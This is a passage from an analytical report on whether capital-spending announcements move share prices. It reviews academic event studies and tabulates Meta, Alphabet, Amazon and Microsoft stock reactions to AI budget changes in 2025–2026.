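If Jensen is right, low-growth companies with high cash flow should lose value when they raise capital spending and gain value when they cut it. When US companies cut spending, only this type's shares rose, as he would predict, although the gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But this type also gained the most when US companies raised spending, which contradicts him.

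The Australian figures support the hypothesis less than they appear to. Low-growth companies lost almost as much when their cash flow was low as when it was high, so the table mostly shows the effect of growth. When Brailsford and Yeoh used a regression with finer groups, however, they found an extra penalty for companies with both low growth and high cash flow. Shenoy and Vafeas's regressions also gave the hypothesis some support, but only at a looser standard of significance.

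Studies also disagree about the role of growth prospects. In Shenoy and Vafeas's regressions, companies with a higher q gained less when they announced spending increases, the opposite of what Chung and colleagues found. Shenoy and Vafeas suggested that investors had undervalued the low-q companies' prospects and that the announcements corrected this. A company's q is therefore an unreliable guide to how investors will react to its budget.

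Company size had a clearer effect. Among US companies that announced increases, one with ten times the assets of another had a return about 0.9 percentage points lower, other things being equal. Shenoy and Vafeas attribute this to investors already knowing large companies well, and so learning less from their budgets. Companies that already spent heavily for their size also gained less, perhaps because investors had come to expect increases from them. All the factors together explained only 12% of the differences in returns.

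There is also reason to doubt the positive averages. Titman, Wei and Xie (2003) noted in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* that companies are more likely to publicise spending that investors will probably like. Studies that gather announcements from newspapers may therefore miss many of the budgets investors would have disliked.

### Poor returns in the following years

Titman and colleagues avoided this problem by using every suitable company's accounts instead of its announcements. They measured how far a company's latest spending departed from its own habits:

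*abnormal investment = (latest capex ÷ sales) ÷ (average of capex ÷ sales over the previous three years) − 1*

A company whose capital spending rose to 12% of sales after averaging 8% would score 0.5. Each year the study sorted an average of 1,635 US companies into five groups by this score, and it tracked their share returns from July 1973 to June 1996. It compared each share's return with that of a benchmark of companies similar in size, market-to-book ratio and recent performance.

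After this adjustment, the two groups with the lowest scores beat the two with the highest by about 2% a year for five years, or roughly 10% in total. By the sixth year, the gap had shrunk to about 1% and was no longer statistically significant.

Asset managers have recently reported much larger gaps. Sparkline's *Surviving the AI Capex Boom* (2025) found that the fifth of US companies with the fastest asset growth underperformed the fifth with the slowest by 8.4% a year between 1963 and August 2025. It also found that companies with rapidly rising capex lagged in all ten sectors of the US market and in other regions.

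Several differences in method make Sparkline's gap look larger. Asset growth includes growth from acquisitions and saved cash, not just capex. Sparkline compared the top and bottom fifths of companies, made no adjustment for size or market-to-book ratio, and ignored trading costs. It weighted companies equally, while Titman and colleagues weighted them by market value, which makes their 2% more relevant to giant companies. Sparkline also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells two funds that put the findings into practice, according to Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors*.

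### How a share can rise on the news and then disappoint

There are two main explanations for why a share price might rise when a company announces spending but poor returns follow. Investors may correctly accept a lower return, or they may expect too much from the spending.

A hypothetical company brings in $100 a year for ever. At a 10% discount rate it is worth $1,000, which is one year's cash divided by the rate. Its managers turn down a $100 project that would bring in $9 a year because the project is worth only $90.

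Then investors become willing to accept a return of 8%, which raises the company's value to $1,250 and the project's to $112.50. The managers announce the project, and its NPV of $12.50 raises the share price by another 1%. Spending and share prices have both risen, and from now on shareholders earn 8% a year instead of 10%, even though the project is a good one and nobody has made a mistake.

If the project will really bring in only $6 a year, but investors believe managers who promise $9, the share price still rises by 1% on the announcement. At $6 a year, the project is worth only $75, so the company loses $37.50 of value, or about 3%, as the results come in. An event study of the announcement would find a 1% gain in both cases.

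*Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) found evidence for the first explanation in the US economy as a whole. If a fall in required returns leads companies to invest more, investment should rise with share prices and be followed by low returns. The investment plans that companies reported in a government survey fit this pattern, but actual investment did not, probably because projects take time to carry out. The plans explained more than three quarters of the variation in yearly investment growth and also helped forecast share returns. AI infrastructure budgets are plans too, so this evidence may be more relevant to them than studies of past spending.

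For individual companies, the evidence leans towards investors having expected too much of heavy spenders. Titman and colleagues found that in the first year, about 24% of the gap in returns between low and high spenders appeared in the three days around each quarterly earnings announcement. Those 12 days make up about 5% of trading days. If heavy spenders had returned less merely because their shares were safer and investors required a lower return, the shortfall should have built up fairly evenly over the year. Its concentration around earnings announcements suggests that profits repeatedly disappointed investors.

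The gap was also larger at companies whose managers had more freedom to waste money. It was 0.23% a month at companies with high cash flow and 0.08% at those with low cash flow, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The gap was 0.23% a month at companies with little debt and 0.10% at those with more.

The gap disappeared from 1984 to 1989, when hostile takeovers were common. Low spenders lost to high spenders in every one of those years, but beat them in 15 of the 17 other years. Titman and colleagues argued that managers who wasted money in the 1980s risked losing their companies to a hostile buyer, so they either restrained themselves or had their companies bought at a good price for shareholders. There is no obvious reason why required returns would have followed the same timetable. But this was a single episode, and much else changed in financial markets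 during those years.

Lamont, by then a portfolio manager at the asset manager Acadian, argued in *Massive AI spending* (2025) that technology companies' high planned investment for that year pointed to below-average returns, whether investors were overpaying or had knowingly accepted low returns. He also described a third possibility, known as catering, in which managers spend because investors are excited about AI and will pay more for companies that invest in it. The shares can then be overpriced even if the data centres turn out to be useful.

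Lamont nevertheless considered capital spending a weak signal on its own and called the AI spending a "yellow flag" rather than a red one. In past periods of overvaluation, companies had often sold large amounts of new stock to take advantage of high prices, but in February 2025 the big technology companies were still buying back their shares.

### Railways and telecoms

Shareholders in earlier infrastructure booms often did badly even though the technology succeeded. Sparkline reported that US railway companies laid more than 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1873. Many later went bankrupt, and the industry took decades to stabilise. Telecoms companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to figures that Lamont took from Doms (2004). WorldCom and Global Crossing then went bankrupt. Morningstar reported that telecom shares fell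 92% and were still 60% below their peak 25 years later. The cost of bandwidth fell by 90%, which helped companies such as Netflix and Facebook grow.

These losses could occur even when managers did not knowingly waste money. Lamont drew on Greenwood and Hanson (2015), who studied booms in which each company planned sensibly for its own customers but gave too little thought to what its competitors were building. When all the new capacity opened, prices collapsed. Such collapses are most likely where construction takes a long time, because prices don't fall until companies have committed the money.

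Still, Sparkline counted these as just two data points, and people remember them partly because they ended so badly. They show that a useful technology can ruin the investors who pay for it, but they don't reliably show how often that happens.

### Applying these results to the hyperscalers

Most of the older evidence comes from companies far smaller than the hyperscalers. In McConnell and Muscarella's sample, the industrial companies that raised their yearly budgets had a median budget of $140 million. In the Australian study, the median company was worth about A$164 million and the median investment was A$34 million. Spending on that scale could transform a company, while even a $20 billion increase is small relative to a hyperscaler's market value.

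The older studies therefore suggest that share prices would react only slightly to hyperscalers' budgets. Shenoy and Vafeas's result on size supports the same expectation, though their formula may not hold for companies many times larger than any they studied. A fall would not be unusual in itself, because shares often fell after spending increases in the older samples too.

Sorting today's companies by growth prospects is also harder. Accounting rules leave much of the value of software, research and brands out of book value. A technology company can therefore have a high market-to-book ratio because of what it built in the past, even if its next data centre is a poor investment. The Australian mining and industrial companies owned more of the kinds of assets that book value includes.

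The hyperscalers also compete directly with one another, and each one's budget affects what the others' data centres will earn. The companies McConnell and Muscarella studied came from many industries and announced their plans on different days, so their average share-price reaction of 1% is a poor guide to what happens when several rivals expand at once.

The long-run results are even harder to apply to a few companies. If a heavy spender is expected to lag its benchmark by 2% a year, and its relative return has a standard deviation of 30% a year, then over five years the expected shortfall is about 10% and the standard deviation is about 67%. The company would still beat its benchmark around 44% of the time. Titman and colleagues could detect the pattern because they averaged over more than a thousand companies for more than two decades.

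Seven large US technology companies, including the four hyperscalers, have recently been strong exceptions to the average pattern. By Sparkline's figures, they returned 27.5% a year between the end of 2014 and September 2025. Their capex had risen from 4% of revenue in 2012 to 15%. Investors who avoided them because of their rising capex would have missed some of the best returns in the market.

Lamont's evidence on the whole economy may apply better to the AI boom, because a few companies now account for so much of the growth in investment. Sparkline cited a JPMorgan estimate that AI companies had accounted for 90% of the growth in capital spending among S&P 500 companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. When hyperscalers raise their budgets, they raise total planned investment across the market. Lamont's evidence suggests that this is a mildly bad sign for shares in general, but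 it doesn't help investors choose between Microsoft and Meta.

The threat of a hostile takeover, which seems to have restrained managers in the 1980s, is largely missing for a company worth $2 trillion, because a bidder would struggle to raise the money. Debt could provide some of that restraint as hyperscalers borrow to build data centres, since Titman and colleagues found a smaller gap in returns at companies that owed more.

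## What happened when the largest technology companies raised their AI budgets?

Between January 2025 and October 2026, the hyperscalers' share prices rose about as often as they fell after a budget increase. Many of the moves were far larger than the NPV rule implies. Meta's shares had also moved sharply after a budget increase before 2025.

On 26 October 2022, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $34–39 billion for 2023, up from $32–33 billion in 2022, and attributed most of the increase to AI computing. Its shares closed 24.6% lower the next day, while the S&P 500 fell 0.6%. But Meta had also reported a 4% fall in revenue and a profit well below forecasts, and had warned of bigger losses in its virtual reality division. On 1 February 2023, it cut its 2023 forecast to $30–33 billion, announced $40 billion of share buybacks and beat revenue forecasts. Its shares rose 23.3% the next day.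 Jensen's free cash flow hypothesis predicts a rise when managers spend less and return cash to shareholders, although the better revenue would also have helped.

The drop in Meta's shares in April 2024 is harder to blame on poor results, because the company beat profit forecasts. However, it raised its budget from $30–37 billion to $35–40 billion, and its revenue forecast for the next quarter was slightly below what analysts expected. The shares fell 10.6% on a day when the S&P 500 lost 0.5%. Meta lost about $130 billion of market value, more than 30 times the $4 billion increase in the budget's midpoint. Investors were probably reacting to several years of spending, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned them that new AI products would take years to make much money.

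### Every quarterly report since January 2025

The tables below show each company's return from the last close before its report to the first close after it, with the S&P 500's return on the same day. The figures for 2022 to 2025, the 2026 figures marked †, and any other details below without a source beside them come from general knowledge of the public record, not from a named source. Readers should check them against filings and price data before using them in calculations. A question mark means the information could not be established.

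**2025**

| Report | Company | Yearly budget | Profit against forecasts | Next close | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Jan | Meta | $60–65bn, already announced on 24 Jan | Beat | +1.6% | +0.5% |
| 29 Jan | Microsoft | About $80bn for the year to June, unchanged | Beat | −6.2% | +0.5% |
| 4 Feb | Alphabet | $52.5bn spent in 2024 → $75bn | Beat | −7.3% | +0.4% |
| 6 Feb | Amazon | $83bn spent in 2024 → about $100bn | Beat | −4.1% | −0.9% |
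| 24 Apr | Alphabet | $75bn, unchanged | Beat | +1.7% | +0.7% |
| 30 Apr | Meta | $60–65bn → $64–72bn | Beat | +4.2% | +0.6% |
| 30 Apr | Microsoft | No new figure | Beat | +7.6% | +0.6% |
| 1 May | Amazon | About $100bn, unchanged | Beat | −0.1% | +1.5% |
| 23 Jul | Alphabet | $75bn → $85bn | Beat | +1.0% | +0.1% |
| 30 Jul | Meta | $64–72bn → $66–72bn | Beat | +11.3% | −0.4% |
| 30 Jul | Microsoft | No yearly figure | Beat | +3.9% | −0.4% |
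| 31 Jul | Amazon | About $100bn → about $118bn (implied) | Beat | −8.3% | −1.6% |
| 29 Oct | Alphabet | $85bn → $91–93bn | Beat | +2.5% | −1.0% |
| 29 Oct | Meta | $66–72bn → $70–72bn | Beat, before a one-off tax charge | −11.3% | −1.0% |
| 29 Oct | Microsoft | Faster growth than planned, no figure | Beat | −2.9% | −1.0% |
| 30 Oct | Amazon | About $118bn → $125bn | Beat | +9.6% | +0.3% |

**2026**

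| Report | Company | Yearly budget | Profit against forecasts | Next close | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Jan | Meta | About $70bn spent in 2025 → $115–135bn | Beat† | +10.4%† | −0.1%† |
| 28 Jan | Microsoft | No yearly figure† | Beat† | −10.0%† | −0.1%† |
| 4 Feb | Alphabet | About $91bn spent in 2025 → $175–185bn | Beat† | −0.5%† | −1.2%† |
| 5 Feb | Amazon | $128bn spent in 2025 → $200bn | Missed | −5.6%† | +2.0%† |
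| Apr | Meta | $115–135bn → $125–145bn | ? | Fell† | ? |
| Apr | Alphabet | $175–185bn → $180–190bn | ? | Rose† | ? |
| Apr | Microsoft | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Apr | Amazon | $200bn, unchanged | ? | ? | ? |
| Jul | Alphabet | $180–190bn → $195–205bn | ? | ? | ? |
| 29 Jul | Meta | $125–145bn → $130–145bn | ? | ? | ? |
| 29 Jul | Microsoft | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Jul | Amazon | $200bn → $220bn | ? | ? | ? |
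| 21 Oct | Meta | $130–145bn → $135–145bn | Missed, but adjusted profit beat | −7% | −1.2% |
| 28 Oct | Alphabet | $195–205bn, unchanged | Missed | −12.6% | −0.3% |
| 28 Oct | Microsoft | About $170bn for calendar 2026; earlier figure ? | Beat | Slightly lower | −0.3% |
| 29 Oct | Amazon | About $220bn, unchanged | Missed | −1.4% | −1.8% |

For October 2026, Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings* gives Meta's closing return, and the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) gives the return on Alphabet's class A shares. The Associated Press's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026) gives Amazon's return. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) gives only the direction of Microsoft's move. Sources differ on how far Amazon fell in February, which *The Great AI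 Squeeze* (Short, 2026) put at 7%.

### Rises and falls after an increase

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised their yearly dollar budgets a total of 18 times in these reports, counting first plans that were above the previous year's spending. The total excludes Microsoft because it rarely gives a yearly figure.

| Company | Increases | Shares rose | Shares fell | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
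| Alphabet | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The size of the move is available for 13 of the 18. Subtracting the S&P 500's return from each gives a rough abnormal return:

*average = −0.1%, standard deviation = 7.5%*

*standard error = 7.5% ÷ √13 = 2.1%*

The average is close to zero, but with so few cases, only an average gain or loss of more than 4% could be distinguished from chance. The true effect could therefore be a 1% gain, as McConnell and Muscarella found for industrial companies, or a loss of 1% or 2%.

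The average reaction was small, but individual shares typically beat or trailed the market by about 6%, and the size of the budget increase was a poor guide to the direction. Alphabet's first plan for 2026 was almost twice what it had spent in 2025, and its shares did slightly better than the market. Meta's shares gained 11% in July 2025, when it raised the midpoint of its spending forecast by $1 billion, and lost 7% in October 2026, when it raised the midpoint by $2.5 billion.

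The company had beaten profit forecasts in 11 of the 13 cases, but its shares still fell in five of those 11. Three of the seven known closing falls of more than 6% came when the company had not raised a yearly budget. Two of these were Microsoft's, and the third was Alphabet's in October 2026.

### Meta and Microsoft in January 2026

Meta and Microsoft both reported earnings on the evening of 28 January 2026. Both beat profit forecasts and were spending much more than a year earlier. The next day, Meta's shares rose 10.4% and Microsoft's fell 10.0%, while the S&P 500 hardly moved.

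Meta's shares rose even though its budget of $115–135 billion was above the roughly $110 billion that analysts had expected. Dislike of AI spending alone would not explain the rise. Meta also forecast revenue of $53.5–56.5 billion for the next quarter, when analysts expected about $51 billion, and said that operating profit would be higher in 2026 than in 2025. Investors could conclude that AI was already helping Meta to sell advertising and that further spending would be worthwhile too. The rise fits the good-projects and strong-demand explanations. Worries about waste may still have limited it, but nobody knows how far the shares would have risen on the same revenue forecast with a smaller budget.

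Microsoft reported capex of $37.5 billion for the quarter that evening, up 66% on a year earlier and a little above forecasts, but announced no yearly budget. Azure, its cloud business, grew 39%, one percentage point less than in the previous quarter. Microsoft's order backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, had more than doubled to $625 billion. However, about 45% of it came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was making large losses.

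A backlog like that normally suggests that new data centres will find customers, but investors had to ask whether OpenAI could pay. Hood also said that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the newly installed chips. Microsoft had kept some for its own AI products and research, where the returns were harder to see. Whether investors saw this as investment in good projects or suspected waste would have depended on whether they trusted Microsoft's judgement.

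Costly outside funding is the least likely explanation for the fall, since Microsoft was still paying for its capital spending out of operating cash flow. Short traced the following week's wider scare over AI spending to this earnings call.

### Alphabet and Amazon in February 2026

The next two budgets were larger. Alphabet announced $175–185 billion on 4 February, and its shares then fell 0.5%, less than the market. Amazon announced $200 billion on 5 February, when analysts had expected about $147 billion. Its shares then fell 5.6% on a day when the S&P 500 rose 2.0%.

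| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Budget surprise | $60–65bn | About $53bn |
| Market value before the report | About $4.0tn | About $2.4tn |
| Fall in share price if all the unexpected spending were wasted | About 1.6% | About 2.2% |
| Actual return minus the S&P 500's | +0.7% | −7.6% |

Even if investors had assumed that Amazon's unexpected spending would earn nothing, that would have justified less than a third of the fall in its market value. Amazon also disappointed investors in other ways. Short reported that earnings per share were $1.95, two cents below forecasts, which is too small a miss to matter much by itself. Amazon's forecast of operating profit for the next quarter was also lower than analysts expected.

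Both companies had evidence of demand. Google Cloud grew 48%, and its backlog rose 55% in one quarter to about $240 billion. AWS grew 24%, its fastest rate in more than three years but half Google Cloud's. Alphabet's stronger demand plausibly offset the cost of a budget that almost nobody had predicted. Amazon had weaker evidence of demand and a larger budget relative to its size. That budget also exceeded its 2025 operating cash flow, so costly outside funding remains a possible reason its stock fell.

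A spending race could also explain part of the fall in Amazon's shares. After Alphabet's announcement, investors could have seen Amazon's $200 billion budget as what it had to spend to keep up. But Alphabet's shares held steady even though it was in the same race, so the race can't be the whole explanation unless investors thought Alphabet was winning.

### April and July 2026

Meta and Alphabet both raised their budgets in April 2026. Meta added $10 billion to the midpoint of its budget range and its shares fell, while Alphabet added $5 billion and its shares rose. Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, according to figures Chittum quoted, so Alphabet's main business was doing well despite fears that chatbots would take its users.

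Meta's increase was larger relative to the company's value, which may have contributed to the worse reaction from investors. However, a larger surprise did not bring a worse reaction in February, when Alphabet's budget exceeded expectations by more than Amazon's and its stock did much better. Without knowing how far the stocks moved in April or what analysts expected of each budget, we can treat the two April reactions mainly as evidence against the idea that any increase is bad news.

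In July, Alphabet and Amazon raised their budgets again, while Microsoft kept its capex steady. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) credited the 9% after-hours gain to both Azure's growth and the steady capex. Investors may have been rewarding demand for Azure, or they may have been relieved that Microsoft had not joined the others in spending more. Relief would fit worries about waste or an arms race.

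It is unclear how much of Microsoft's 9% gain lasted until the next close. After its October report, the shares rose as much as 4% that evening but closed lower the next day. The closing reactions of Alphabet and Amazon are unknown. For Meta, the only evidence is indirect. Kiplinger described its 7% fall in October as its worst day since July, so the shares had fallen at least about that much on some day in July, possibly the day after its report.

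### Meta on 22 October 2026

Meta's share price fall in October is the clearest example of how little the headline budget can explain. The company raised the bottom of its budget range from $130 billion to $135 billion and kept the top at $145 billion. The new midpoint was in line with analysts' forecasts, but an early fall of 3% grew to 7% by the close. Meta lost more than $124 billion of market value (Ingham, 2026, *Meta loses $124bn in value*), about 50 times the $2.5 billion increase in the midpoint.

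Meta's business results were mostly good. Its revenue of $64.6 billion and its fourth-quarter revenue forecast both beat expectations. Kiplinger reported that earnings of $3.83 a share fell short, while *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that adjusted earnings beat forecasts. Both reports can be right, because adjusted earnings leave out some costs that companies treat as unusual.

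Legal costs were a more obvious problem. On the day of the report, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over its handling of Facebook users' data. That was about 1.4% of Meta's value. Even if investors learned of the order only after the previous close and expected Meta to pay in full, it leaves most of the fall unexplained:

*−7% − (−1.2% for the market) − (−1.4% for the order) = −4.4%*

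The remaining loss is nearly $80 billion. Meta planned to appeal, so the order's true effect was probably smaller and the unexplained loss larger.

The lack of a 2027 budget could account for much of it, since Meta told investors only that it expected "to continue investing aggressively". In an invented example, if investors raised their forecast for 2027 from $160 billion to $200 billion and thought the extra $40 billion would earn nothing, Meta should lose about 2.3% of its value. Similar revisions for 2028 would double that loss. A vague sentence about next year can therefore matter more than a $5 billion change at the bottom of this year's range. Meta had also raised its total commitments, which cover leases, energy, hardware and cloud capacity, from nearly $700 billion in July to about $825 billion, by Ingham's figures.

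Funding was also a new worry. Ingham reported that Meta told investors it would have to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the coming years, perhaps starting that autumn. Meta also created a class of non-voting shares. Phillips noted that it could sell these to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. He owned about 13% of the company and had about 61% of the votes.

This evidence most directly supports the explanation that outside funding is costly, since Meta announced the evening before the fall that it needed such funding. Waste is also a plausible explanation, because outside shareholders had no practical way to stop Zuckerberg from spending. An arms race would produce the same fall. The idea that a large budget signals strong demand fits poorly, since investors sold despite good revenue news. UBS analyst Stephen Ju disagreed with the sellers and thought three years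 of AI investment were starting to pay off in Meta's advertising, according to Kiplinger.

Meta had also raised the bottom of its range in July and October 2025. In July its shares rose 11.3%, helped by a revenue forecast well above expectations. In October they fell 11.3% after Meta said that capex would grow by notably more in 2026 than in 2025. Both October falls came with unwelcome news about the following year, which is at least consistent with investors caring more about where spending is heading than about the current budget.

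Shares did not always rise on the day a company cut its budget. The carmaker Tesla cut its capex forecast from $25 billion to $20 billion and beat profit forecasts, yet its shares fell 3.1%. Its operating expenses had also risen 39%, so the fall does not clearly show how investors respond to a cut.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon a week later

Alphabet's shares had the worst reaction in either table, although the company had not changed its budget. They fell 12.6% on 29 October, the largest fall since they began trading in 2004. The loss of about $500 billion was the second largest by any company in one session, according to Morningstar's *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026).

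Sources differ on how far Alphabet's profit fell short of forecasts. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) gave the same $2.12 a share as 罗, almost 30% below forecasts. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss* gave $2.67 against a forecast of $3.00, a miss of 11%. The difference of $0.55 a share comes to about $6.8 billion, roughly the after-tax value of the quarter's $8.7 billion investment loss. Kiplinger's figure therefore probably excludes that loss and is the better measure of how Alphabet's own business did. By either figure, profit and revenue both missed forecasts for the first time since the end of 2022.

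Analysts were more concerned about search. Search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter and below the 15% analysts had expected. At $63.4 billion, it was only about $1.7 billion short of expectations. But Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush thought the slowdown outweighed everything else in the results, Kiplinger reported. Investors feared that AI answers were making search less profitable, and a permanent problem in Alphabet's largest business could justify a fall of several hundred billion dollars in its market value.

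Google Cloud's revenue grew 103%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), but it was still only half of search revenue. Investors seem to have accepted that cloud demand was strong but still worried about search. The arms-race explanation fits this well. If Alphabet has to spend heavily on AI to keep its search users and then earns less from each search, the spending protects the business without making it more valuable. In Kitson (2026), *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, the analyst Dan Ives considered the companies' spending broadly in line with expectations but wrote that this was the first quarter in which the case for AI damaging search had "legs".

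Microsoft had almost none of these problems. Its results had beaten analysts' forecasts, and its revenue guidance for the next quarter was also above forecasts (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The AI company Anthropic had also committed to buy at least $44.9 billion of computing from Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not it used the capacity. Capex was below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Yet the shares closed slightly lower on a day when four in five S&P 500 stocks rose.

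If investors were mainly worried about waste, Microsoft's lower capex should have helped its share price. But Microsoft had shown little restraint, since late deliveries caused some of the shortfall and it expected to spend over $50 billion in the next quarter. The sharp fall in Alphabet's shares that day may also have hidden a favourable response to Microsoft's news.

Amazon's evening share price was an even worse guide to the next day's close. Chittum reported a fall of about 7% that evening, after Amazon released its results on 29 October, but the stock closed only 1.4% lower the next day, while the S&P 500 fell 1.8%. AWS was growing fast, but profit and advertising revenue missed forecasts and online retail sales grew at their slowest rate in three years.

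Microsoft fell 1.6% and Alphabet another 1.4% on the same day, though neither had released new results, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside*. Amazon therefore did no worse than companies that had announced nothing. Investors might have been unconcerned by its results, or they might have expected them, since Amazon's shares had already fallen on the day of the report. Amazon had also left its budget unchanged, so investors had little reason to revise their view of its spending.

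### Alibaba and Tencent

China's largest cloud companies announce fewer comparable budgets. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, said in March 2025 that capital spending would be a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue, and in November it said spending would fall short of the plan. Neither statement can be tied to a specific closing move in Tencent's share price.

Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, announced on 24 February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Its New York shares closed 10% lower that day. They had gained 8% four days earlier, when Alibaba reported strong results and said it would spend more in the next three years than in the previous ten. So investors already knew much of the plan, and over the weekend they had also learned that the US government wanted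 tighter limits on investment to and from China.

On 24 September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had originally planned. Its Hong Kong shares closed 9% higher. Wu made the announcement at a conference instead of with quarterly results, so investors were not also reacting to earnings news, as they are when the hyperscalers announce their budgets. But Alibaba also presented a new AI model and a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia that day, and either could have contributed to the gain.

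## What do event studies of AI spending find?

Event studies of AI spending cover builders, chiefly the hyperscalers, which construct AI infrastructure, and adopters, such as banks and retailers, which announce plans to use AI in their own business. In a study of five builders, shares did better when managers cut their capex guidance, but raising it had no reliable effect. Among adopters, the largest study found an average loss of less than 0.2%. Results from smaller studies range from a loss of almost 5% to a gain of more than 5%, though differences in method probably explain much of that range.

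### Why results for adopters don't settle the question for builders

Yu and colleagues found that AI adoption among S&P 500 companies had little connection with capital spending, and suggested that most adopters buy AI services through cloud platforms rather than building much themselves. A retailer that rents an AI service can cancel it if the results disappoint, but a hyperscaler that has bought $20 billion of chips needs years of paying customers to recover the cost.

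The same news can help companies that adopt AI and hurt those that build it, because adopters' spending is builders' revenue. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable AI model that, by its own account, had cost unusually little to train. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some market commentators concluded that forecasts of chip demand, and the capital spending plans that relied on them, were too high.

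Data centres can be good investments even if share prices react weakly when companies announce that they are adopting AI. If an AI service saves a bank $100 million a year and a cloud company charges the same amount for it, the bank's shares should not move, although the cloud company has gained a good customer. The bank's shares should also stay where they are if all its rivals buy the same service and competition forces the banks to pass the savings on to customers.

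### Capex guidance from five large technology companies

*AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, covers five very large US technology companies from 2019 to 2025. The student sorted the capex guidance in their earnings call transcripts and press releases by hand into three groups: up, down, and flat or unclear. The student also recorded whether managers explicitly described the spending as AI or as general technology infrastructure.

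The student measured abnormal returns with the market model and compared the groups in a regression that controlled for the earnings surprise, divided by the share price to make companies comparable. For example, if a company with a $200 share price earned $2.50 a share when analysts expected $2.30, the surprise would be 0.1%.

Abnormal returns were higher after cuts than after flat or unclear guidance. Once the student controlled for the earnings surprise, neither increases nor the AI label had a robust effect. The student concluded that investors saw cuts as a sign of discipline and a lower risk of overbuilding, not as a retreat from AI.

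McConnell and Muscarella had found the opposite for industrial companies, whose shares lost about 1.7% when they cut their budgets. A gain after a cut fits the waste and costly-funding explanations and counts against the idea that investors mainly treat capex as a sign of demand. But five companies reporting four times a year for seven years produce at most 140 announcements, and the comparison divides these into smaller groups. Suppose 20 were cuts, 60 were increases and 60 were flat or unclear, and the standard deviation of returns was 5%:

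*standard error for cuts = 5% × √(1/20 + 1/60) = 1.3%*

*standard error for increases = 5% × √(1/60 + 1/60) = 0.9%*

To be statistically significant, the average return would then have to differ from the flat group's by about 2.5 percentage points after cuts and about 1.8 points after increases. The study would probably miss a 1% gain or loss after increases, so its null result doesn't show that investors were indifferent to them.

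When cuts are rare, a single case can also strongly affect the average. In a sample of ten cuts, the 23.3% rise in Meta's stock in February 2023 would add 2.3 percentage points. Controlling for the earnings surprise would not remove the effect of the buybacks and strong revenue that Meta announced with that cut.

The thesis also compares new guidance with the company's earlier guidance rather than with analysts' expectations. As in McConnell and Muscarella's study, some of the increases may have been smaller than investors expected, which could hide any dislike of unexpected increases.

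The result for cuts may not apply to today's budgets either. None of the four hyperscalers announced a lower yearly budget in 2025, so any cuts they made in the sample probably date from 2019 to 2024, when they were spending far less. Investors may also have become less tolerant of increases since the sample ended. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in July 2026 after it raised its budget and reported negative free cash flow, according to Fortune (2026). Including that fall, the hyperscalers' shares fell after nine of their 18 budget increases since January 2025 and rose after seven. The reaction to the other two is unknown.

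### Splitting the return into forecast revisions and a remainder

The student then tested whether the reaction to capex guidance came from changes in analysts' profit forecasts or from something else. For each report, this required the share's two-day return and the change in analysts' forecasts, which came from a database called I/B/E/S. A regression across all the reports then estimates how returns usually move with forecasts:

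*two-day return = a + b × forecast revision + remainder*

The first part, *a + b × forecast revision*, is the return that would normally accompany such a change in forecasts. The thesis treats the remainder as a change in how highly investors value the company for a given profit forecast.

Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5, so a 1% rise in forecasts normally goes with a 1.5% rise in the share price. A company cuts its capex budget, analysts raise their profit forecasts by 2%, and its shares gain 8% over two days. The forecast revision accounts for 3 percentage points of the gain, and the remainder is 5 points.

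The last step is to run the capex regression separately on each part of the return. If both regressions use the same reports and controls, the two effects add up to the effect on the whole return. For example, capex cuts might be associated with a return 4 percentage points higher, with 0.5 points in the forecast part and 3.5 in the remainder.

The student found that the effect of capex guidance was mainly in the remainder. This makes it less likely that shares did well after cuts simply because analysts had become more optimistic about profits. It is weaker evidence that investors were rewarding discipline, because most of the effect would also be in the remainder under several other explanations.

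If a company cancels $5 billion of servers that would have lasted five years, it saves $5 billion of cash, but its depreciation falls by only $1 billion a year, and it loses the revenue the servers would have brought in. Analysts mostly forecast profits for the next few years, so they may hardly change their forecasts, even if the cut adds billions to the company's value. The gain would then appear in the remainder, the part of the stock's move that forecast changes don't explain, whether investors expected less waste, worried less about funding or expected higher profits in the 2030s.

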